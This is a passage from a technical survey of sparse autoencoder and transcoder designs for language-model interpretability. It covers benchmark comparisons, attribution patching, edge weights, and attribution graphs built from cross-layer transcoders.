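where TopK keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The loss is just the squared error, ‖x − x̂‖². The rule comes from the k-sparse autoencoders that Makhzani and Frey proposed in 2013. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to language models at OpenAI, in work that first appeared in 2024. Because k sets L0 exactly, two TopK SAEs are easy to compare at the same sparsity.

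Features can still die under TopK, because a feature that never reaches the top k receives no gradient. Without countermeasures, up to 90 percent of the features died in Gao and colleagues' experiments. To reduce this, they initialized each encoder row to point in the same direction as its decoder column. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the highest-scoring dead features to reconstruct the error left by the active features, which gives those dead features a gradient again. With both changes, only 7 percent of the features were dead in their 16-million-feature SAE, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4's residual stream.

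That SAE recovered 98.2 percent of the loss, but when its reconstructions replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10 percent of GPT-4's compute.

Gao and colleagues compared TopK SAEs on GPT-2 Small with ReLU, gated and ProLU SAEs, the last being another design with a learned threshold. With 32,768 features, TopK had a lower squared error than ReLU and ProLU at equal L0, and its error was comparable to the gated SAE's. With 131,072 features, they instead measured the effect on the model's predictions, and TopK did better than all three alternatives. TopK's advantage over ReLU in squared error grew with dictionary size.

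Another test measured how well simple patterns of words could explain when a feature is active. Explanations of TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall (the share of real activations they predicted) of explanations of ReLU features, and at least 0.9 times the precision (the share of predicted activations that were correct). This suggests that TopK removes many of the weak, spurious activations that make ReLU features hard to describe.

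A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token k active features, however simple or complicated the token's vector is. Whether a feature is active also depends on the other features' scores, so changing one score can switch another feature on or off. Finding the largest scores requires a partial sort, whereas a JumpReLU encoder handles each feature separately.

### BatchTopK: sharing the budget

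Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda proposed BatchTopK in 2024 to let the number of active features vary between tokens again. During training, the method keeps the B × k largest scores across a batch of B tokens. The average L0 is still k, but a complicated token can use more features than a simple one.

After training, a token's coefficients should not depend on the other tokens in its batch, so a BatchTopK SAE switches to one fixed threshold. Researchers estimate this threshold from the smallest scores kept in training batches. In the table at the start of this section, the smallest score kept is 0.8. The encoder is then a JumpReLU with the same threshold for every feature.

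An ordinary TopK SAE can run in the same way. The TopK SAEs that accompany the SAEBench benchmark come with a threshold equal to the average k-th largest score, which gives about the same L0 as exact selection. TopK and JumpReLU SAEs differ mainly in how they set the threshold, so their similar performance is not surprising. *AbsTopK* (2025) compares the two on six SAEBench measures in eight settings and reports no difference larger than 0.08. JumpReLU scored higher in 39 of the 48 comparisons.

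### Matryoshka: nested dictionaries

Matryoshka SAEs, named after the Russian nesting dolls, change the loss and can use any selection rule. The features have a fixed order, and the first few thousand must reconstruct the input by themselves. A longer list that includes them must do so as well, and so on up to the full dictionary. For a series of widths m, the loss adds up the errors

‖x − (b_dec + f₁d₁ + … + f_m d_m)‖²

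The aim is to keep general concepts from disappearing into specific ones. Suppose "mammal" and "pig" have perpendicular directions of length 1, and a vector about a pig is their sum. An ordinary SAE could represent this vector with a single feature that points along the sum, and leave its "mammal" feature inactive. This uses one active feature instead of two, but the "mammal" feature no longer covers all mammals. This problem is called feature absorption.

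Now suppose that the smallest dictionary contains "mammal" but not the feature for pigs. Its squared error on this vector is 2 if "mammal" is inactive and 1 if "mammal" is active at strength 1. The loss therefore favors keeping the general feature active, and the larger dictionary has to add only what is specific to pigs.

These SAEs reconstruct less accurately than ordinary ones because their early features have to serve several dictionaries at once and so cannot specialise as freely. Researchers also have to choose the dictionary widths, with little evidence to guide them.

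### The Rational SAE: learning the activation function

All these encoders use an activation function whose general shape researchers chose in advance. Yin, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Sparse Autoencoder*, let training find the shape. Their encoder turns a score z into

f = C_out × max(0, P(t) / Q(t)), where t = z / C_in

P is a polynomial of degree 9. Q is 1 plus a sum of non-negative terms up to degree 8, so it is always at least 1 and P/Q stays finite for any finite input. All features share 20 numbers, which are the 18 coefficients of P and Q and the scales C_in and C_out.

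Yin and colleagues start from a trained SAE. For a ReLU SAE, they set P(t)/Q(t) = t, which reproduces it exactly. A JumpReLU SAE has a different threshold for each feature, and one shared function cannot reproduce all the thresholds. So they divide each encoder row by its feature's threshold, adjust the bias, and multiply the decoder column by the same threshold. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged but gives every feature the same jump. They then fine-tune all the weights and the 20 new numbers, with a penalty that keeps L0 at its original value. A run takes 4 to 25 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

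Extra training could improve an SAE even without a new activation function. To check for this, Yin and colleagues repeated the procedure with the activation function frozen. The table gives the squared errors, multiplied by 100, for SAEs with 4,096 features at layer 8 of Pythia-160M:

| Starting SAE | L0 | Before fine-tuning | Activation frozen | Activation learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 122 | 2.60 | 2.54 | 1.69 |
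| JumpReLU | 155 | 1.34 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| TopK | 160 | 1.30 | 1.29 | 1.24 |

Learning the activation function accounts for 93 percent of the ReLU SAE's improvement. The function started as an ordinary ReLU, and training gave it a smooth jump near zero, much like the one built into JumpReLU. The SAEs that already had a sharp cutoff gained little, so the function's shape above the cutoff seems to matter much less than having a cutoff.

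These gains may not carry over to circuits. The Rational SAE did worse than the original SAE in 11 of 153 comparisons on Pythia-160M, and all 11 were at an L0 of 40 or less. For TopK SAEs with 4,096 features, it reduced error by 13.3 percent at an L0 of 640 but by only 0.6 percent at an L0 of 20. A readable circuit graph needs few active features, so it would use SAEs from the range where the method helps least. Yin and colleagues checked that a classifier could still read the same concepts from the features, but did not otherwise study whether the features become easier or harder to interpret.

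### Seven designs on one benchmark

The main evidence for most new designs has been that they reconstruct vectors better at equal L0. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) asked whether such gains carry over to other uses. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU, gated, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK, Matryoshka with BatchTopK selection, and p-annealing. The last is a ReLU SAE whose penalty gradually changes from the L1 norm towards L0 during training.

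Each design came in three widths (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features) and six levels of sparsity, with target L0 values from 20 to 640. The SAEs decomposed the residual stream at layer 8 of Pythia-160M and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. All of them trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

SAEBench measures loss recovered, automated interpretability and absorption. It also tests how well an SAE can be used to identify concepts from single features (sparse probing), change one attribute of a city or person without affecting others (RAVEL), remove a misleading correlation from a classifier, separate related classes, and remove dangerous biological knowledge from the model.

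For the largest SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, the gated design compares with the others as follows:

| Measure | Best design at typical L0 | Gated SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered, L0 below 100 | BatchTopK | Fourth of seven, behind BatchTopK, TopK and JumpReLU |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Better than ReLU, worse than p-annealing |
| Removing a misleading correlation | Matryoshka | Between ReLU and Matryoshka |
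| Separating related classes | Matryoshka | Between ReLU and Matryoshka |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Between ReLU and Matryoshka |
| Sparse probing | Matryoshka or close to it | In a narrow range with the other designs |

Karvonen and colleagues plot scores for automated interpretability and knowledge removal but do not rank the designs on either measure. In their summary of the results, they say that TopK, BatchTopK, p-annealing, gated and JumpReLU SAEs are often difficult to tell apart.

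The designs rank differently depending on the metric. Gated SAEs recover more of the loss than Matryoshka SAEs but separate concepts less well. P-annealing does better than gating on absorption but worse on loss recovered. The ReLU SAE comes last on loss recovered, yet wide ReLU SAEs with an L0 above 200 have the highest sparse probing scores. The ranking also depends on sparsity. Between an L0 of 100 and 500, most designs recover about the same share of the loss, and only p-annealing and ReLU recover clearly less.

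Larger dictionaries improve reconstruction and interpretability scores for every design, but they also worsen absorption, although only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. Most other designs also get worse at removing misleading correlations as width increases. This fits the idea that a large ordinary dictionary splits general concepts into many narrow ones. However, Matryoshka SAEs showed no advantage in removing correlations on Pythia-160M. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that such a small model represents the tested concepts too weakly.

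An early benchmark result was misleading. In December 2024, the ReLU SAEs seemed to have relatively little absorption, but after the team trained the SAEs better, they had the most of any design. The researchers believe the original SAEs showed little absorption because they had many dead features.

### How much the benchmark scores can support

Some of these comparisons now look weaker. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested the benchmark, in part by running each evaluation five times on the same SAE with different random seeds. When the test for separating classes deleted 50 features, scores averaged 0.094, and two SAEs had to differ by 0.083 to be reliably told apart from a single run of each. For the probing test with the most datasets, a difference of 0.004 was enough.

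Chanin also found that when the tests deleted 500 features, the scores for removing correlations and separating classes fell during training, even though training should improve an SAE. Deleting only 10 features avoided this for some SAEs, but the correlation score still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs. On synthetic data with known features, better SAEs tended to get lower correlation scores when the test deleted many features. Chanin concludes that researchers should not use either test to judge SAEs.

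*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar pattern for BatchTopK SAEs trained on Qwen3-8B with different amounts of data. With 100 times as much data, loss recovered rose only from 98.4 to 98.9 percent, while the score for removing correlations fell from 0.28 to 0.18. The score for separating classes also fell.

Matryoshka SAEs therefore lose two of the measures on which they led, and the case for them rests mainly on absorption, RAVEL and sparse probing. Chanin found that RAVEL's overall score and the larger probing test were among the more reliable measures. Even so, most of the benchmark's tests could not distinguish Matryoshka SAEs with different numbers of nested widths. On several tests, a different number of widths scored best in each of three training runs.

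Evidence from synthetic data also supports nested dictionaries. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds vectors from 16,384 known directions, so researchers can check whether an SAE has found them. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, despite poor reconstruction. SAEs with a matching pursuit encoder, which picks features one after another, reconstructed the vectors best but matched the directions poorly. JumpReLU and BatchTopK SAEs performed about equally on both measures.

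But two thirds of the synthetic features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can be active only if its general parent is. Matryoshka SAEs use nested dictionaries to capture this structure, so the test favours them if concepts in real language models are less hierarchical.

Averages over a whole dictionary can also hide problems in the features that contribute most. Zhang and Wang (2026) point out in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that most scores count each feature equally, however much it contributes. In the median SAE they examined, the ten most frequently active features supplied 7.8 percent of the total activation on an input, and in some SAEs they supplied over 30 percent. The features with the largest shares were systematically less interpretable than the rest. Sparser SAEs tended to concentrate more of their activation in a few features, so a low L0 can make a graph smaller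 while giving more weight to its least interpretable nodes.

### Do readable features steer better?

Researchers also steer a model by adding a feature's decoder direction to the residual stream while it generates text. He et al., for example, found a refusal feature in Qwen3-4B. On one set of prompts, adding its direction raised the share of unsafe requests refused from 68.5 to 95 percent. But it also raised the share of harmless requests refused from 3 to 52 percent.

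Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, covering five designs, six levels of sparsity and three language models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B). They measured interpretability with SAEBench. To measure steering, they had a language model rate whether the steered text expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and remained fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so a zero on any of them makes the score zero.

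Wang and colleagues compared every pair of SAEs and counted how often the more interpretable one also steered better. Kendall's τ, the share of pairs ranked the same way on both measures minus the share ranked in opposite ways, was 0.298, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.16 to 0.42. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE steered better in about 65 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

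The relationship varied with the design:

| Design | Kendall's τ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 0.42 | 0.06 to 0.72 |
| TopK | 0.39 | 0.03 to 0.70 |
| ReLU | 0.36 | 0.03 to 0.65 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.00 to 0.64 |
| Gated | −0.20 | −0.55 to 0.19 |

The gated result comes from only 18 SAEs, and its interval includes zero and overlaps all the others. A negative τ would mean that the more interpretable gated SAEs tend to steer worse than other gated SAEs, not that gated SAEs steer badly. Sparsity also seems to matter. The relationship was strongest at an L0 of about 50 (τ = 0.54). At an L0 of about 520, τ was −0.22, although that interval also includes zero.

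Amplifying many features has little effect on a model's output, so Wang and colleagues selected features by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence in its next token. This improved steering scores by an average of 52.5 percent over the best earlier method based on a feature's effect on the output. Among the selected features, interpretability was no longer correlated with steering performance (τ ≈ 0).

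The weak relationship between interpretability and steering scores makes sense because they test different parts of the autoencoder. The interpretability score depends on when a feature is active, which the encoder determines. Steering adds the feature's decoder direction whether or not the encoder would have activated the feature. An encoder can detect a concept reliably even if adding the matching decoder direction has little effect on the model. A high interpretability score is therefore poor evidence that a feature influences the output, and a circuit graph needs separate evidence of that influence.

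### What the public releases use

Training SAEs for every layer of a language model is expensive, so many researchers use published collections. He and colleagues compare five large ones, including their own:

| Collection | Language models | Vectors decomposed | Selection rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU |
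| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | Residual stream | TopK |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Instruction-tuned Qwen3 | Residual stream, attention and MLP outputs | JumpReLU |

He and colleagues chose JumpReLU for their collection because earlier work had found it slightly better than gated and TopK SAEs, and because Gemma Scope had worked well in practice. They set a target L0 of 80 or 160, so their SAEs aim for a fixed average number of active features while giving each feature its own threshold. Recent experiments also often use BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, from October 2026, covers both, along with JumpReLU.

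None of the five collections uses gated SAEs. Researchers still train them for comparison, as Karvonen and colleagues did in 2025 and Wang and colleagues in 2026, and Wieciech and colleagues have developed a signed version. But Chanin and Garriga-Alonso left gated SAEs out of their synthetic benchmark. Simpler training methods have replaced the gated loss, but the JumpReLU encoders in Gemma Scope and its successor still compute the same function as a gated encoder.

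## How features become nodes and edges

An SAE splits a single vector into features, but a model computes its answer using many vectors in many layers. To build a circuit graph from features, researchers have to split all these vectors, work out which features matter, and measure how strongly each feature influences later ones.

### A dictionary for every module output

Because the residual stream is a sum, splitting each of its terms also splits the stream. Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, did this for GPT-2. They trained one SAE on the word embeddings and one on the output of every attention layer and MLP layer. Leaving out the decoder biases, the stream at any point in the model is then

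x = p + the sum, over all earlier modules, of (f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + error)

where p is the embedding of the token's position, and each module has its own coefficients f, directions d and error term. In GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, the input to the last MLP layer is the sum of p and 24 vectors with dictionaries: the word embedding, 12 attention outputs and 11 MLP outputs. If 30 features were active in each dictionary, this input would be the sum of 720 weighted directions, 24 error terms and p. Each becomes a node at that token position.

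Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, also trained SAEs on the residual stream after every layer of Pythia-70M. The stream is a running sum that already includes the outputs of earlier modules, so adding a stream feature to those modules' features would count the same information twice. Stream features instead serve as intermediate nodes, with edges from the previous block and to the next one.

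In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, the error terms accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. Replacing every module output with its reconstruction would therefore create a different model, with errors that build up from layer to layer. Keeping each error term as a separate node avoids this, so the graph computes exactly what the model computes on the same input.

This exactness doesn't show that the dictionaries are good, because a dictionary whose features were never active would also give an exact graph, made entirely of error nodes. Each error node holds a whole vector, which nobody can label the way they would label a feature. Ge and colleagues remove these nodes before searching for a circuit, whereas Marks and colleagues score them along with the features.

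### Scoring nodes by their effect on the output

Most features that are active on an input have little to do with the behaviour under study. To find the relevant ones, researchers choose a number m that measures the behaviour. For the choice between "is" and "are", Marks and colleagues use log P(are) − log P(is), where P is the model's probability for each word. They take two inputs, such as "The teacher" and "The teachers", and calculate how m changes on the first input if one node takes the value it has on the second. This is the node's indirect effect:

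effect = m(with a set to a′) − m(with a unchanged)

Here a is the node's value on the first input and a′ is its value on the second. When there is only one input, a′ is set to zero.

Measuring this effect exactly takes a separate run of the model for every node. Attribution patching estimates it from a single gradient:

effect ≈ (slope of m with respect to a) × (a′ − a)

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for all nodes at once. For an error node, a and a′ are vectors, so the product is a dot product.

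The estimate is accurate only if the slope stays roughly constant between a and a′. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 2, and we set it to 0. Each unit of the coefficient adds 0.1 to m directly. The feature also drives a neuron that switches on when the coefficient passes 1.25 and adds 0.2 to m for every unit above that. At a coefficient of 2, the feature contributes 0.2 directly and 0.15 through the neuron, so removing it lowers m by 0.35. But the slope at 2 is 0.3, so attribution patching predicts a drop of 0.6. If we instead raise the coefficient from 0 to 2, attribution patching uses the slope at 0, which is 0.1, and predicts a rise of 0.2 when the real rise is 0.35.

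Integrated gradients use the average slope along the path from a to a′. Marks and colleagues average over ten points, which in the example are the coefficients 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.8. The neuron is on at three of them, so the average slope is 0.16 and the predicted drop is 0.32, close to the true 0.35. The method takes more compute because it needs ten gradients and can't process two nodes together if one depends on the other.

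In Pythia-70M, a single gradient accurately estimated the effects of most nodes but underestimated those of nodes in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients. Accuracy also depends on the size of the intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* reports 2026 experiments in which gradients closely matched the measured effect of shifting a feature by a quarter of a standard deviation. With a shift five times as large, the measured effect per unit of shift usually differed from the gradient by more than half the gradient's size.

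### The weight of an edge

A node's effect on m adds up all the routes by which it reaches the output. To separate the routes, we need to know how an upstream feature i changes the score of a downstream feature j. The edge weight is

W_ji = e_j · (J d_i)

where d_i is the upstream feature's decoder direction and e_j is the downstream feature's encoder row. J is the Jacobian of the block between them, the matrix that converts a small change in the block's input into the resulting change in its output.

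The following example uses two dimensions, with d_i = (0.6, 0.8) and e_j = (0.5, −0.25). The block passes its input x on and adds the output of one neuron:

block(x) = x + (0.5, 0) × ReLU(x₂ − 1)

If the upstream coefficient is 2 and nothing else is present, the input is (1.2, 1.6). The neuron is on, so

J d_i = (0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8, 0.8) = (1.0, 0.8)

W_ji = 0.5 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3

The direct route, e_j · d_i, contributes 0.1 of this weight, and the neuron contributes 0.2. Removing the upstream feature lowers its coefficient by 2, so the edge weight implies that the downstream score will fall by 0.6. It falls by only 0.35, because the neuron switches off partway through the change. These are the same numbers as in the previous example, with a feature's score in place of m. The edge weight would be only 0.1 with the neuron off, so the weight applies to one input and not to the model in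 general.

### What the selection rule does to the estimate

An edge predicts a change in the downstream feature's score, which the downstream layer's SAE then converts into a coefficient. Suppose the lowest score a TopK encoder keeps is 1.0, and another feature has a score of 0.9, so its coefficient is 0. An intervention raises that feature's score by 0.2 without changing any others. Its coefficient jumps from 0 to 1.1, and it displaces the feature that scored 1.0, whose coefficient drops to 0. A standard graph predicts neither change because it includes only the features that were active before the intervention, and the only score that changed belongs to an inactive feature.

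Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in real SAEs. In each test, Li took a pair of public SAEs on the residual stream of neighbouring layers and set one active feature in the earlier layer to zero. On five pairs of TopK SAEs, this changed which features were active in the next layer in 74 to 89 percent of cases. Reducing that feature's coefficient by only 10 percent did so in 19 to 25 percent of cases. When a feature switched on or off, its coefficient typically changed 6 to 10 times as much as its score.

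To fix this, Li adds the predicted change to every downstream score, including those of inactive features, and then applies the TopK rule again. The feature in the example would then have a predicted score of 1.1 and become active. If the block is exactly linear along the intervention, this procedure gives the exact coefficients. The table shows the median size of the prediction error, divided by the size of the true change in the coefficients. Predicting no change would give a value of 1.

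| Model and layers | Selection rule | Cases where a feature switched | Share of squared change from switching features | Error, old selection | Error, selecting again |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | TopK | 84% | 77% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | TopK | 89% | 73% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | TopK | 88% | 80% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | ReLU | 69% | 5% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

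ReLU features also switch on and off often, but this has little effect because a feature's coefficient starts at zero when it becomes active and grows from there. A small change in the feature's score therefore makes only a small change in its coefficient. The ReLU and TopK SAEs in the last two rows also differ in their training, but a gap this large is consistent with the mathematical difference between the rules.

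Li did not measure gated or JumpReLU encoders, but their coefficients also jump when a score crosses its threshold. Graphs that keep the old selection should therefore have the same problem as with TopK, although a feature that becomes active does not push another one out. The severity depends on how large the thresholds are and how many scores lie close to them. In a gated encoder, the gate has no slope, so the edge into an active feature depends only on the magnitude path. To predict whether the gate will open or close, a researcher has to calculate the change in the gate score separately.

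More accurate coefficients did not lead to better predictions of the model's output. In a test on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Li put the predicted coefficients back into the model, kept the error term from before the intervention, and ran the remaining layers. The average error in the predicted change in m was 0.146 with the old selection, 0.285 with the new one, and 0.237 for a prediction of no change.

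The frozen error term explains this result. In the example with a cutoff of 1.0, the reconstruction gains 1.1 units of one direction and loses 1.0 of another, although the vector barely moves. The error term must therefore change by nearly as much in the opposite direction. In the real SAEs, the part of the reconstruction that came from switching features typically changed by 1.25 to 1.72 times as much as the vector did. Holding the error term fixed leaves this excess in the model.

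The same problem affects paths with several steps. Li predicted coefficients two blocks later by decoding the predicted change at the middle layer and passing it on. The error was 0.884 with the old selection and 0.999 with the new one, but only 0.053 when Li followed the change through both blocks without the middle dictionary. A path through a chain of stream features can therefore be almost useless for prediction, even if each edge is a correct derivative.

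The output test covered one task and one pair of SAEs, so it doesn't show which graph is better for finding circuits. Selecting again helps identify the features an intervention switches on. If a researcher needs only the exact coefficients after a few interventions, running the block again is simpler, and it was also faster on the graphics processor Li tested.

### Transcoders: encoding the input and decoding the output

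The edge in the two-dimensional example had a weight of 0.3 or 0.1, depending on whether one neuron was on. A real MLP layer has thousands of neurons, so an edge through it can have a different weight on every input. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, addressed this by changing what the autoencoder has to reproduce. A transcoder encodes the input of an MLP layer and decodes it into the layer's output:

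f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec f + b_dec

The loss is ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖² plus the usual L1 penalty on the coefficients. It differs from an SAE's loss only in the target, which is the layer's output instead of x. Ge and colleagues developed the same method in the same year.

A transcoder feature reads the residual stream before the MLP layer and writes to it afterwards, so no edge has to pass through the neurons. Leaving out attention and normalisation, a feature i in one layer contributes

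f_i × (d_i · e_j)

to the score of a feature j in a later layer. The first factor depends on the input, while the second depends only on the weights. In the two-dimensional example, the second factor is 0.1 on every input. The route through the neuron now appears as two edges, one into a transcoder feature for that layer and one out of it. The graph still contains a nonlinearity, but it is inside the nodes, where a feature is either active or not.

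The fixed factor also gives information about untested inputs. The dot product of a feature's encoder row with each token's embedding shows which tokens would directly activate the feature. For one feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small, the highest-ranking tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", all endings of European surnames.

Transcoder features did not seem to be less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE, both trained on layer 15 of Pythia-410M, without knowing which features came from which. They judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features to be interpretable. Across three models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders also preserved the model's predictions at least as well as SAEs did at a given L0.

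However, an SAE describes a vector that the model has already computed, while a transcoder replaces part of the computation and could reach similar outputs in a different way. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP layer, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Without the transcoder features that closely matched single neurons, the similarity fell to about 0.05. So the fixed edge weights are exact for the transcoder, but they may not describe how the MLP layer works.

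Attention needs separate treatment. If we fix a head's attention weights at the values they have on the input, the head becomes linear. With its other matrices combined into one, W_OV, a feature at position s contributes

(attention weight from t to s) × f_i × (e_j · W_OV d_i)

to the score of feature j at position t. With MLP layers replaced and attention weights fixed, every edge is linear, and a feature's score is the sum of the contributions from earlier nodes and the encoder bias.

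Ge and colleagues used this to trace a GPT-2 feature that is active inside square brackets. In text such as "[1 1 1 [2] 3]", a feature for opening brackets contributes slightly more than 100 percent of the traced feature's coefficient at the tokens "1" and "2", and 314 percent at "3". The shares can exceed 100 percent because a feature for closing brackets makes a negative contribution, and one bracket has already closed before "3". On average, 84 percent of the positive contribution passes through a single attention head.

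The usual method for finding the important part of such a graph calculates every node's attribution and then deletes the weak nodes. This can keep a node even if most of its attribution ran through deleted nodes. Ge and colleagues instead stop the gradient at each weak node during the backward pass, so that earlier nodes receive no attribution from paths through it. On 20 prompts that test whether the model can tell which of two people receives an object, this method consistently recovered more of the correct answer's score with the same number of nodes.

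### Cross-layer transcoders

If several layers strengthen the same information, a separate transcoder for each layer produces a chain of nearly identical features. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", for example, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a path made up of seven Copenhagen features in a row. Their cross-layer transcoder shortens such chains by letting one feature write to many layers. A feature has one encoder row, which reads the stream at its own layer, and a different decoder direction for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one:

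f(l) = JumpReLU(W_enc(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) f(1) + W_dec(2→l) f(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) f(l)

Here W_dec(1→l) holds the directions that features from layer 1 write to layer l. The loss sums the squared errors of all layers and adds a tanh sparsity penalty, a kind that Anthropic had earlier abandoned for its SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders with up to 10 million features on an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Replacing every MLP layer with the transcoder's reconstruction gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on about 50 percent of test prompts. The test is demanding because an error in any layer can affect all later ones, and because it used only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80 percent confident. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports a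 similar test on the image generator FLUX.1, in which replacing all 32 MLP layers with transcoders preserved the overall composition of the pictures but changed fine details such as textures and small objects.

Because a replacement model that gives a different answer from the original half the time is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt. They fix the attention weights and normalisation scaling factors at their original values and add the error terms back to the MLP outputs. All the local model's vectors and predictions then match the original model's exactly on that prompt.

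### The attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how the local replacement model arrives at its output. The nodes are the token embeddings, the active features, the error terms and the most likely next tokens. An edge from feature s to feature t has the weight

f_s × the sum, over the layers l that s writes to before t, of e_t · (J_l d_s(l))

where J_l covers only the routes through the residual stream and the fixed attention heads. Unlike W_ji, this weight includes the upstream coefficient, so it is a contribution to the score on one prompt. A feature's incoming edges add up to its score.

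One example comes from *The Circuits Research Landscape* (2025), a review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations. For the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", the graph for Gemma 2 2B has a path from Dallas to features for Texas, and from there to features that make the model output "Austin". It also has paths from Dallas to Austin that skip the Texas features.

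Even short prompts can produce millions of edges. To decide which ones to keep, Ameisen and colleagues first take the absolute value of every edge weight and scale each node's incoming edges so that they add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these scaled weights, a node's total influence on another along paths of any length is an entry of

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

Pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically removes about 90 percent of the nodes. Because the calculation uses absolute values, two paths that cancel each other out can both look important.

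The same matrix gives two measures of how much of the computation the features explain. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that runs from the token embeddings through features alone. Suppose the output gets 70 percent of its input from one feature and 30 percent from an error node, and the feature gets 80 percent from an embedding and 20 percent from another error node. The replacement score is then 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The completeness score is less strict. It is the average share of each node's input that does not come directly from error nodes, with more weight on nodes that have more influence on the output.

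On one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues' cross-layer graph had a replacement score of 0.61, compared with 0.37 for transcoders trained one layer at a time. The completeness scores were closer, at 0.80 and 0.78. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reaches replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. These scores come from different models and prompts, so they do not show that one transcoder is better than another.

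Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, made a more controlled comparison. They trained cross-layer transcoders with four selection rules on Qwen3-8B-Base and scored them on the same 100 prompts:

| Selection rule | Active features per token, all layers | Variance unexplained | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
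| TopK in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| BatchTopK across layers | 289 | 29.0% | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| TopK across layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The best rule picks the 360 strongest features from all 36 layers together. It kept as many as 14 features in a middle layer and fewer than one on average in the last. JumpReLU came second on both graph scores even though it reconstructed the MLP outputs worst, probably because it had more active features to carry influence. It was also the hardest to train, since 41 percent of its features died and L0 stayed above its target of 360.

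Better reconstruction does not always make a better graph. When Lindsey and colleagues added a direct linear connection to ordinary transcoders for GPT-2, reconstruction improved but replacement scores generally did not. Fine-tuning transcoders to preserve the model's predictions brought those predictions closer to the original, but did not raise the replacement score either. They also found it best to train with 5 to 10 times as many active features as the final graph should have, then prune the excess.

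### What fixed attention and inactive features leave out

Fixing the attention weights keeps the edges linear, but the graph cannot show why a head attended to a particular token. In the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally" because certain heads attend to the token that followed the first "Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues found that the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku traces the prediction back to the earlier "Sally" but leaves out the role of "Aunt". For a multiple-choice question, the graph shows the model copying the letter B from the correct option, but not how the model identified that option as correct.

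The attention weights can also be broken down. Before normalisation, a head's attention score is a product of the vectors at two positions, so it equals a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. Ge and colleagues applied this decomposition to a sentence in which "WebM" appears twice and GPT-2 has to predict the second "M". The largest contributions to the attention score paired a feature for "Web" at the current position with a feature at the earlier "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". The difficulty is the number of pairs, since with 700 active features at each position, a single attention score has 490,000 terms.

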